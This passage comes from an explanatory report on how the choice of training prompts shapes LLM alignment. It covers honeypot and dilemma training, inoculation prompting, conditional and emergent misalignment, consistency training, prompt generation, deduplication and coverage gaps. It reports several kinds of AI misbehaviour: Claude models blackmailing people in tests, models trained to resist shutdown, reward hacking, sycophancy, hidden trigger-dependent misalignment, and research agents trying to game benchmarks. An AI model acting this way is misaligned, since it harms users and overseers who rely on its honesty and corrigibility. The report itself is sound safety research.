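The prompt rewrite made only small changes, such as removing cases where users introduced themselves by name or gave more background than a real person would. The dilemmas stayed the same, so the comparison suggests that polishing the prompts has little effect, but it doesn't test how much the choice of prompts matters.

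The table also shows that a temporary system prompt was enough to produce useful answers to honeypots but not to users' dilemmas. Perhaps a lesson has to be clearer when the training situation is further from the test. But the dilemma dataset was also much smaller, and the two datasets used different temporary system prompts. The honeypot answers also never went through the final rewrite, so the dilemmas' 28-fold advantage in tokens may come partly from better answers.

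Better answers are less likely to explain how the models did outside the honeypots. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on dilemmas did better than the models trained on either honeypot dataset. Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on close copies of a test can therefore make the test less informative without making the model much safer.

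Kutasov and colleagues also improved the starting model without prompts, using Anthropic's early training on constitution documents and stories. After the same short chat training, the blackmail rate was 19% with this material and 65% without it. In a separate test, they put several versions of a smaller model through the same RL, and the versions trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage.

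Outside Anthropic, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of stated reasons on a simpler behavior. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions with the final answer in a box, then checked whether it would still use the box when asked for things like gift advice and technical instructions. After training on examples alone, it used the box 10.3% of the time. When every training answer began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

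They then replaced that statement with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes. The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers, so the new sentence produced about 60% of the improvement. Other filler sentences worked less well, with rates as low as 21.5%, and the researchers can't explain why any of them helped. Anthropic lists no neutral filler among its temporary system prompts. Some of the fall from 15% to 3% might therefore come from changes in the answers other than the added ethical reasoning.

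Reasons can also spread bad behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models to resist being shut down, and the answers with the most explicit reasons for staying in operation had the strongest effect in 36 new scenarios. Training on answers written by GPT-4.1 produced stronger trained behaviour than training on a model's own answers, but it also reduced accuracy on difficult science questions more.

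### Asking for bad behaviour to avoid teaching it

In the experiments so far, changing the answers or the reward made large differences. Inoculation prompting, a technique that two groups published at the same time in 2025, makes large differences by changing only the prompts.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that cheat by hard-coding the result a visible test expects. A model trained on such solutions learns to cheat. The researchers also trained the model on the same solutions with an instruction added to each prompt, asking for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. When tested without that instruction, this version cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained on the unaltered prompts. With two of the four wordings they tried, it solved more problems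 than it had before training, although every answer in the training set cheated.

In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed that the method can separate two habits that always occur together. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they trained it with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the system prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without them.

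A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. If a model choosing between Spanish and English gives Spanish a probability of p, one Spanish example in SFT pushes it towards Spanish with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Suppose p is 1% with an ordinary prompt and 95% after the instruction to speak Spanish. The push then falls from 0.99 to 0.05, because the model would probably have answered in Spanish anyway. The model still gives capitals a low probability, so the push towards them stays strong.

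The evidence mostly fits this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. Irrelevant instructions, such as not to write any C#, did much worse. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction describing the unwanted behaviour worked, while a similar one that left out the description had no effect.

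The same reasoning suggests that training on a good answer should change the model more when the prompt makes that answer less likely. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on their honeypots reduced misalignment more when the well-behaved answers followed a system prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. A curator can therefore choose prompts that strengthen or weaken the effect of training on the answers, but first has to know whether the answers are good or bad.

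Inoculation has practical problems too. Its effect depends on the exact wording of the prompt. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, but the prompt was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". In early tests, the protection seemed to weaken with longer training. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested also became more likely to misbehave when asked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that some inoculation prompts did not bring out the unwanted behaviour at all, perhaps because the model refused to comply.

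More seriously, the unwanted behaviour may remain. Narrow training on bad answers can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the misalignment can return when a prompt resembles the ones in training.

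In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the format of those 90 examples. Inoculating it by training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this behavior when the question came without a system prompt. When the question came with the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the behavior, although results varied widely between training runs.

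*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes the same weakness when the cue is an invented word. Prompts that negated the instruction, or replaced the invented word with ordinary English synonyms, often still produced misaligned behaviour.

The danger may be smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as in RL. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they restored that exact prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. Similar or opposite prompts no longer caused any misalignment when the model had trained on its own answers. Qwen3-32B didn't get the same protection from training on its own answers, so the result may depend on the model. The effect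 matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation in production RL.

Ordinary prompts can hide bad behaviour in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. When they asked it to format its answers as a Python string, the figure was 25%. They also trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison, while the rest were safe. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The harmless prompts limited where the bad behaviour appeared but did not remove it. A curator who adds good examples to a flawed dataset therefore needs to test the model on prompts that resemble the flawed part.

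RL can also produce this kind of split. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) built starting models that mixed different ways of responding to two kinds of prompt. RL on either kind made the model worse on the other. In one version, the two kinds were reading-comprehension questions and easy science questions, and performance on the kind left out of training fell to zero in every run. The starting models were artificial, so the result shows that this can happen, not that it usually does.

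### Models that train on their own agreement

Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts, or to agree with itself across several attempts, which removes most outside judgement from the training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They first trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults. Five of the methods then produced new training answers, for example by taking the model's most confident answer out of three or asking it to improve its own draft. The other two used pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading cue, and trained the model to treat both the same way.

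The effect varied by fault. With the five answer-producing methods, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews fell in half the runs, as expected by chance. The paired-prompt methods had larger effects in the same directions. One of them, which makes the model's activations match across the two prompts, cut reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 19.

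The theory predicts that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes misalignment more common if misaligned answers tend to score higher, and that the effect grows with the number of answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers flatter the user and flattery always scores highest. The highest-scoring of three answers will then be flattering 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the time. If flattery always scores lowest, the figure is 0.3³, or about 3%.

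In the experiments, scores were only weakly related to misalignment, and choosing among answers explained little of the improvement in the other faults. Training on one unselected answer per prompt was enough to reduce reward hacking by 7.1 points, but it left sycophancy almost unchanged. Having the model revise its drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points.

Africa and Mani suggest that retraining weakens habits that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that are stable. The sycophantic answers they studied followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks took many forms. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

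The starting model mattered even when the method stayed the same. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, which had no instruction training before the researchers added the fault. In the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions, the average change was −0.2 points. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with paired prompts because their starting models usually gave honest answers to the plain prompt. Africa and Mani's models already tended to flatter on the plain prompt, so the training taught them to flatter on both prompts.

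When Africa and Mani used an outside reward model to choose the answers, reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell again but sycophancy rose, so a separate judge didn't solve the problem. The training also affected behavior other than the faults they had introduced. The average compliance score on a test of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Because the researchers created the faults on purpose and results varied greatly between runs, the percentages may not carry over to ordinary models. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model is as safe as before just because it trained only on its own answers.

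### How much the prompts decided

The case for ranking the judge first rests mainly on two comparisons. Training on OpenAI's conversations produced no measurable improvement with a generic reward, and training on Anthropic's dilemmas produced very little until Claude rewrote the answers. In either case, a curator who chose the prompts perfectly would still have failed if the grades or answers were poor.

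But these comparisons are somewhat biased against the prompts, because replacing the whole reward is a much bigger change than tidying the wording of some prompts. Bigger changes to the prompts had bigger effects. Moving the dilemma from the assistant to the user improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and adding unused tool definitions to chat prompts helped in Anthropic's RL. Inoculation changed what a model learned from the same answers. Measuring how much prompts and rewards each contribute would require training a leading model on several very different prompt sets, each with several different rewards, which nobody has done yet.

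The results make more sense if the grades or answers determine which behaviour gets stronger, while the prompts affect how widely the model applies it. Depending on the prompt, the same bad code can teach a model to cheat in general or only when asked. The person choosing the prompts can therefore limit the damage from a flawed judge, but only if they know about the flaw. If they never read the answers, they couldn't write the right inoculation prompt.

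It is less clear why some lessons spread and others stay confined to certain prompts. Good behaviour trained in OpenAI's health conversations spread to coding, even though 95% of the training was ordinary data. Training on poisoned fish recipes changed behaviour only on prompts about fishing and the sea when 80% of the recipes were harmless. One possible explanation is that honesty and caution fit what the starting model and its ordinary rewards favour, so nothing in training pushes the model to restrict them to health. Poisoning people conflicts with everything else in the dataset, and the model can fit both by treating fish as a special case. If so, a curator should worry most about bad examples that share an obvious feature, because the model can learn to misbehave only when that feature is present. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

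Companies ran the two largest studies on their own models, using many of their own evaluations, and other researchers can't repeat the training. Most of the independent experiments used smaller open models or OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and relied on SFT. They support parts of the companies' findings but can't confirm how large the effects are in the strongest models.

| Study | Models | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
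|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, health only | OpenAI model, size not given | 95% of the training data, computing budget | Last 5% became health conversations with a reward for good behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, reward test | OpenAI model, size not given | Conversations | Reward for good behaviour or for general helpfulness | Significant gains on 7 of 10 evaluations, or on none |
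| Kutasov and colleagues, honeypots | Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompts | Answers with more ethical reasoning | 15% misaligned, down to about 3% |
| Kutasov and colleagues, dilemmas | Claude Sonnet 4 | Rest of the pipeline | No prompt rewrite, or no answer rewrite | 2% misaligned, or 19% |
| de la Fuente and Conmy | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Prompts and boxed answers | A sentence stating the rule | Boxing outside mathematics rose from 10.3% to 94.5%; a neutral sentence gave 62.5% |
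| Wichers and colleagues | Open models, mostly 2 to 8 billion parameters | Answers | Prompts that ask for the bad behaviour | Less bad behaviour after training |
| Tan and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4.1 | Answers | System prompt that names one of two habits | The model learned mainly the other habit |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o | Model after training on 90% insecure code | Test questions, plain or with a coding format | Under 0.4% misaligned, or 25% |
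| Africa and Mani | Open models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Consistency methods | Fault in the starting model | Reward hacking usually fell; sycophancy usually rose |

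## Getting the prompts: people, users and models as authors

Models wrote many of the prompts in those experiments, but a curator can also commission people to write them or collect them from a product's users. Models can generate prompts from a few examples, from lists of topics, or without either. As people contribute less, prompts get cheaper and people read a smaller share of them.

### Writers and red-teamers

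A developer commissions prompts by telling writers what kinds of request it wants, collecting their work and checking some of it. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts used in Constitutional AI. General collections can be smaller, such as Dolly, from the software company Databricks, which has about 15,000 examples.

Labour is the main cost. If a writer earns $20 an hour and produces a usable prompt every five minutes (both figures are illustrative), 100,000 prompts cost about $167,000.

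Human authors also tend to have similar ideas. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) noted that most instructions people write are for popular language-processing tasks. Red-teamers probably overuse whatever worked on the model they were attacking, so their prompts can look varied while relying on a few tricks that no longer work on newer models.

Some developers pay people to work on the hardest prompts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), describes working with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. Other models supplied the worked solutions.

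### Conversations with real users

A company with a popular chatbot already has millions of prompts, and collecting them costs almost nothing. Outside researchers often use public logs such as WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They usually filter the conversations, keep the users' messages and have a newer model write new answers.

The supervised fine-tuning data for the open model Olmo 3 included 302,406 WildChat examples, according to a table reprinted in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Tülu 3, an open training recipe, combined chat logs with many other sources. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that Tülu 3's developers collected 23,327,961 candidate prompts and produced 939,344 training examples, or about one for every 25 candidates.

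Filtering can remove much of what makes logs realistic. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) keeps only English, non-toxic first messages from WildChat, so it loses the harmful requests that real people made and the later turns in which users correct the assistant or push back. To cover harmful requests, it adds prompts from two safety collections, which make up a tenth of the mix. The makers of those collections therefore chose the form of most harmful requests the model is trained on.

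NVIDIA replaces the later turns with simulated ones. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model plays the user to continue conversations from WildChat and from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. It follows strategies that people wrote, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification.

Logs over-represent the service's users, their countries and languages, and the tasks they thought it could do. Conversations with GPT-3.5 presumably include few of the long jobs that people now give to AI agents. A curator can check for this by comparing the dates and task types in the logs with current use.

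### A few seeds, many prompts

Self-Instruct is the standard way to turn a few human prompts into many. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks with their labmates at the University of Washington. Each round then works as follows:

1. The software picks eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and shows them to GPT-3.
2. GPT-3 writes new instructions in the same vein.
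3. For each instruction, GPT-3 writes an answer and any text that the task needs, such as a review to classify.
4. Software discards malformed examples and instructions that closely resemble one already in the pool. The rest join the pool.

This produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a random 200, each with one example, and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

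The fixed quota of six human-written examples limits drift. By the end, human-written tasks made up 0.3% of the pool. If the software had picked all eight examples at random, a human-written one would have appeared about once in 38 rounds, and GPT-3 would mostly have been working from its own output. The quota also ties every new prompt to the same 175 tasks. *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from them too, so one laboratory's ideas from 2022 were still shaping new training sets.

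Whether the generated instructions are diverse depends on how one measures diversity. Wang and colleagues found that many new instructions shared few words with any seed. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, repeated the method with Llama 3 and found that most instructions kept to the patterns of the seeds. Both findings can be true, because a model can reuse a seed's pattern with different words.

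GPT-3 also produced some kinds of example more often than others. When it wrote sentences for a task about detecting grammatical errors, most were grammatical. Wang and colleagues fixed this by having the model choose the label first and then write a sentence to match. A curator who needs both harmful and harmless requests could do the same.

Expansion can be even more mechanical. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA turned 565 finance questions written by experts into templates, then filled in companies from the S&P 500 index and years from 2019 to 2024. A model paraphrased the results. Filtering left 366,243 questions with answers, or about 650 for each expert question. The set covers large American companies thoroughly, but it lacks any type of question that the experts didn't think of.

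### Grids and personas

With a grid, people write lists instead of example prompts. Software combines the entries, and a model writes a prompt for each combination, as with OpenAI's traits and domains. NVIDIA used a list of 24 actions to generate about 20,000 requests for coding agents, which a judge model filtered down to roughly 15,000. For its simulated customer-service conversations, NVIDIA had a model write the list too. The model proposed subject areas and split them into narrower ones, resulting in 279,116 conversations across 838 areas.

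A grid lets its curator directly control how often each topic appears. However, it may give a rare combination as much weight as a common one, and it omits anything not on its lists.

Personas, which are descriptions of invented users, add variety in who is asking. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had three open models write 743,010 personas, using lists of 177 countries and 575 occupations. In early versions, Swiss personas were often watchmakers or software engineers, while those from Eastern Europe and Asia leaned towards farming. The researchers then drew occupations independently of country, which removed the stereotype but also made each job about equally common in every country, unlike in the real world.

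Doan and colleagues were mainly concerned with style. Prompts written by models tend to sound like one wordy, well-punctuated person who speaks a single language. To change this, they had models rewrite existing prompts in the voice of a persona, including its typing habits, and produced about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

The rewriting only partly worked. A judge model rated 67.1% of the conversations as matching the persona's style. Messages became longer for personas who write a lot but barely shorter for those who write little, possibly in part because the pipeline rejects any rewrite less than half as long as the original. On a stricter check, only about three-quarters of the rewritten messages made exactly the same request as the originals. That matters for safety prompts, where one added detail can change whether the model should help.

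### Prompts from an empty conversation

Magpie uses a chat model to generate prompts without seeds or lists. A chat model learns from conversations in which a fixed marker opens each user's turn. If it receives only that marker, it continues with a message that a user might send. The researchers save the message as a prompt and give it back to the model to get an answer.

Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four GPUs to generate three million prompts in 1.55 hours. Generating the answers took another 50 hours. The whole dataset cost about $0.12 per 1,000 examples, and the prompts account for roughly $11 of the total, based on their share of the computing time.

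Xu and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 has implicitly memorised the mix of instructions from its training. If so, Meta's unpublished choice of prompts for the model also shapes every dataset that others extract from it, and anyone who chooses a starting model is partly choosing the prompts too.

More than half the prompts in the set generated by the larger Llama 3 model are requests for information. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of either set as potentially harmful, and most of the flagged examples involved specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. It assigned about 30 of the three million examples (0.001%) to violent crime.

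The gaps showed after training. A model trained on 300,000 filtered Magpie examples refused 80% of jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to get around a model's safety training, while Meta's chat version refused 93%. Meta trained that version on over ten million examples, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. The evidence is clearer for mathematics. The Magpie model solved 48% of a set of school-level problems, and adding 150,000 examples on mathematics, code and reasoning raised that to 63%.

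Magpie still did well on general requests. Xu and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 base model on various datasets and compared the resulting models with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting for answer length. The model trained on 300,000 unfiltered Magpie examples won 22% of comparisons. The model trained on WildChat's 652,000 conversations won 15%, and the one trained on GenQA, a synthetic set of 6.5 million, won 9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because the answers in these datasets also came from different models, but it suggests that a larger dataset isn't necessarily better.

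### Models that set problems for each other

In self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. One model can do both under different instructions. In the programming version described in *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the proposer writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program on that input to find the correct output. An automatic gate decides whether the problem enters the training pool. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for problems that are difficult for the solver.

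People may still supply a starting point. The proposer in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) has to stay within a given topic, such as arithmetic. In *Search Self-play* (2025), people provide a set of known answers, and the proposer writes search questions that lead to them.

These methods suit subjects where software can check the answers or people already know them. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) applies the idea to alignment. A model called the creator estimates how much the solver could learn from each prompt in a set, then writes variations on the most promising ones. Ideally, it would choose the prompts on which the solver falls furthest short of the best possible answer, but nobody knows that answer, so the method approximates the gap. If the approximation depends on an inconsistent judge, the creator may favour prompts that confuse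 the judge over ones that teach the solver.

The main resource self-play needs is computing power, and its main weakness is that the proposer learns to write whatever earns a reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewarded a proposer for problems that would push the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems. In theorem proving, this encouraged renamed copies of the seed problem given to the proposer, until the researchers gave more weight to novel problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that problems for a theorem prover got worse over long runs when the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's results. The researchers remedied this by adding another model to guide the proposer. Software could still check the answers in both cases, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the problem was worth setting.

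### Removing prompts that nobody has read

All of these methods produce repeats, and software usually removes them. Self-Instruct uses a score called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In its usual balanced form, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2 × (words in the shared sequence) / (total words in both texts)

Self-Instruct rejects a new instruction if its word-overlap score with any instruction in the pool is 0.7 or more. The questions "How do I get into my own house without a key?" and "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key?" each have 11 words and share 10 in order, so they score 20/22, or 0.91. The filter would keep whichever came first. But a model needs both to learn which difference matters, and without one it could treat locked-out owners and burglars alike.

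A curator can raise the similarity threshold for removing prompts, compare meanings instead of words, or exempt pairs that need different answers. Magpie's filters remove a prompt only if its numerical representation exactly matches another's, so they keep close variants.

Quality filters favor some kinds of prompts over others. In one Magpie set, a model rated each prompt for clarity and difficulty, and software kept those rated good and at least moderately hard. It then selected the 300,000 with the longest answers. This process could remove a frightened user's message because it is confused, or a question because its answer takes only two lines. Xu and colleagues also suggest using reward scores to remove poor answers, including refusals. If the prompts are removed too, the set loses requests that the model correctly declined.

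Human checks don't always cover the difficult cases. NVIDIA translated its safety examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra into six languages, translated them back into English, and dropped those whose similarity to the original was below 0.8. This removed 10–15% of the examples in each language. Staff spot-checked the highest- and lowest-scoring translations, which could reveal obvious failures but not whether 0.8 was the right cutoff.

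People may read only a small part of a prompt set. In a hypothetical example, a team writes 300 seeds, has a model expand them to 100,000 prompts, and reads a random 500 of the new ones before filtering. Every seed survives the filtering.

| Step | Prompts left | Of these, read by a person | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the seeds | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| A model expands the set | 100,000 | 800 | 0.8% |
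| Software removes near-duplicates | 65,000 | about 625 | 1.0% |
| A judge model removes low-quality prompts | 50,000 | about 550 | 1.1% |
| A classifier removes toxic prompts | 45,000 | about 525 | 1.2% |

The share of prompts that the team has read rises after each filter only because the software deletes unread prompts. The team has read about 275 of the 55,000 deleted prompts, and it did so before knowing the software would delete them.

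A random sample can also miss rare kinds of prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 is about self-harm, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. Reading what each filter removed is a better use of time. If 500 of the 5,000 prompts deleted as toxic were parents' questions about poisons, reading 50 of the deleted prompts at random would turn up about five of them, enough to show that the filter has a problem.

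### Automating the choice of prompts

Software can also take over choosing the prompts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in 2026 through the Anthropic Fellows Program, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and data, trained the model, and used the scores to plan the next attempt.

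The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Of these, 94% used data made from templates or by programs, 88% used public datasets, and 74% used the target model's own output. In 55%, the agents built near-identical pairs of examples that differed only in the feature the model had to learn, and a strict duplicate filter would break up such pairs.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the problem. The gap on one benchmark is the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score of 1, so the share closed is

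(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore closes 60% of the gap. The agents' target was the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Starting the agents from human ideas gave no measurable improvement.

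People still made the decisions that defined success:

- The benchmarks. The team chose the ten problems and the tests for each, and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a test. It also kept one test per problem hidden from the agents.
- The budget. Each search could last up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.
- The target. The team picked models that still had plenty of room to improve on the problem in question.
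- The limits. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and the team rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability.

The choice of benchmarks had a large effect. When the agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) with only one benchmark, they closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks that they hadn't optimised for, they closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. People who hand over the prompts can therefore still steer the result by choosing the tests, but only towards what those tests measure.

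The study gives mixed evidence on what choosing data can achieve alone. In an experiment on sycophancy, agents that could choose any permitted data but could train only with SFT closed 4.5% of the gap. Adding a training objective that keeps the model close to a chosen set of its own answers raised this to 18.7%, and agents with no such restrictions reached 26.4%. The experiment tested one problem on one small model, with a single run for each condition.

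In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an automated alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, which may have made it easier to improve. The search also optimised the audit score directly, so the result may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved outside the audit.

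Automated search narrowed much as generated prompts did. On jailbreaks, teams that started from five different human ideas explored more widely at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the search, nearly all their methods belonged to one family. The agents also sometimes tried to cheat. Monitoring flagged 39 methods, none of which became a reported result. In 10 of them, the agent had created training data that copied a benchmark's format.

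Chen and colleagues warn that the approach can't address failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Someone has to notice that a situation is missing from the prompts before an agent can write prompts for it.

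## Finding the situations the prompts leave out

A coverage gap is a kind of situation that occurs in use but that the training prompts rarely or never include. To find gaps, a curator needs a separate list of the situations the prompts should cover, because reading the prompts won't reveal what is missing. The curator can then count how many prompts match each entry.

### From a specification to a coverage map

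That list can come from the specification, once someone has split it into statements precise enough to test. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 495 statements about good behaviour from Anthropic's first constitution, public consultations and psychology. It cut these to 185 and used a language model to rewrite each as an instruction for choosing between two answers, such as picking the one that discloses no personal information. The researchers checked the results by hand and found that 88.5% needed no changes.

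They then trained models on sets of these principles and tested each principle separately. The models did well on principles that named something to avoid but struggled with those that named something to aim for, a difference that a single safety score would have hidden.

Kyrychenko and colleagues also used a statistical method to cut 58 principles to 15, and the model trained on those 15 still did well on safety benchmarks. A shorter list is easier to map, but the study used single-turn conversations, so two principles that differ only when a model uses tools could have looked like duplicates.

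Principles don't describe whole situations, so a coverage map combines them with other features of a prompt:

- Topic, such as medicine, finance or network security.
- Format, such as a single question, a long conversation, a document to edit or a task that runs for hours.
- Tools, from none at all to tools that can change things outside the conversation.
- Stakes, meaning how much damage a bad answer could do and whether anyone could undo it.
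- Conflict, meaning which principles pull in different directions.

Even a small map has too many cells to fill evenly. Fifteen principles form 105 pairs that could conflict. Combining these with 20 topics, four formats, three levels of tool access and three levels of stakes gives 75,600 cells, so 100,000 prompts would average 1.3 per cell. Software testers have the same problem and often settle for covering each pair of values, for example every conflict with every topic and every topic with every format. The largest pairwise table, conflicts by topics, has 2,100 cells, so 100,000 prompts would average about 48 per cell.

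A model usually has to sort the prompts into cells, and its mistakes matter most in cells with few prompts. Suppose 50 of 100,000 prompts involve an agent that lacks permission for the next step. A classifier that finds all 50 but also wrongly includes 1% of the rest would put about 1,050 prompts in that cell, so the cell would look well covered. Reading 20 of them would expose the error, because only about one would belong there.

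An empty cell isn't always a problem, because some combinations never occur and training on similar situations may be enough. OpenAI's model, for example, improved on health evaluations even though its trait training included no health conversations. The curator can test the model in each cell and multiply its failure rate there by how often the situation comes up. The figures below are invented.

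| Situation | Training prompts | Cases per million requests | Failure rate in tests | Expected failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a plain chat | 62,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Harmful request late in a long, friendly chat | 1,500 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Harmful request to a model with tools | 40 | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Agent that lacks permission for the next step | 0 | 100 | 40% | 40 |

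By this measure, the curator should start with requests to models that can use tools, even though another cell is empty. If a failure with tools does ten times as much harm as a bad chat reply, the two bottom rows matter far more than the others. The frequencies are usually the least reliable figures in such a table, since they come from past use and a new product can change them within months.

### Why random prompts miss rare situations

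If a situation makes up a fraction f of all requests, then n prompts drawn at random will include no example of it with probability (1 − f)^n. For small f this is close to e^(−fn). The results for a situation that occurs once in 100,000 requests are:

| Prompts drawn at random | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | under 0.01% |
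| 50,000,000 | 500 | practically zero |

A service that answers 100 million messages a day would meet this situation about 1,000 times a day. One or two training examples would hardly affect the model, especially in RL, where the answers sampled for a prompt may not differ in a useful way. To get 500 examples by random sampling, the developer would need about 50 million prompts.

A rare situation can be a combination of fairly common features. Suppose that 2% of prompts involve a task the model can't complete, 2% leave it unclear which systems the model may touch, and 2% give the model access to systems outside the test. If these features are independent, all three occur together in about one in 125,000 prompts. A curator who counted each feature separately would find about 2,000 examples of each in a set of 100,000 prompts and might conclude that the set covered all three, even though it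 may contain no prompt that combines them.

Writing rare prompts on purpose takes much less effort than finding them by sampling. At one prompt every five minutes, a person could write 500 in about 42 hours, and a model could write them in minutes.

Models can also help to think of the situations, to a limited extent. For the "difficult advice" dataset, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was taking extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude then proposed several kinds of prompt for each relevant principle in the constitution. This turned one known problem into many situations, but it couldn't have shown the researchers that the problem existed.

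### What Claude 4's safety training left out

Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for misalignment while training was still under way. The assessment found that the models sometimes blackmailed people or took other harmful actions when they worked with tools in fictional tests. They had also become more vulnerable to jailbreaks and harmful system prompts. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail:

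- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging it.
- It had spread from other parts of the training, such as the part meant to improve Claude's abilities.
- The safety training had gaps, so in some situations the model went back to habits from pretraining.

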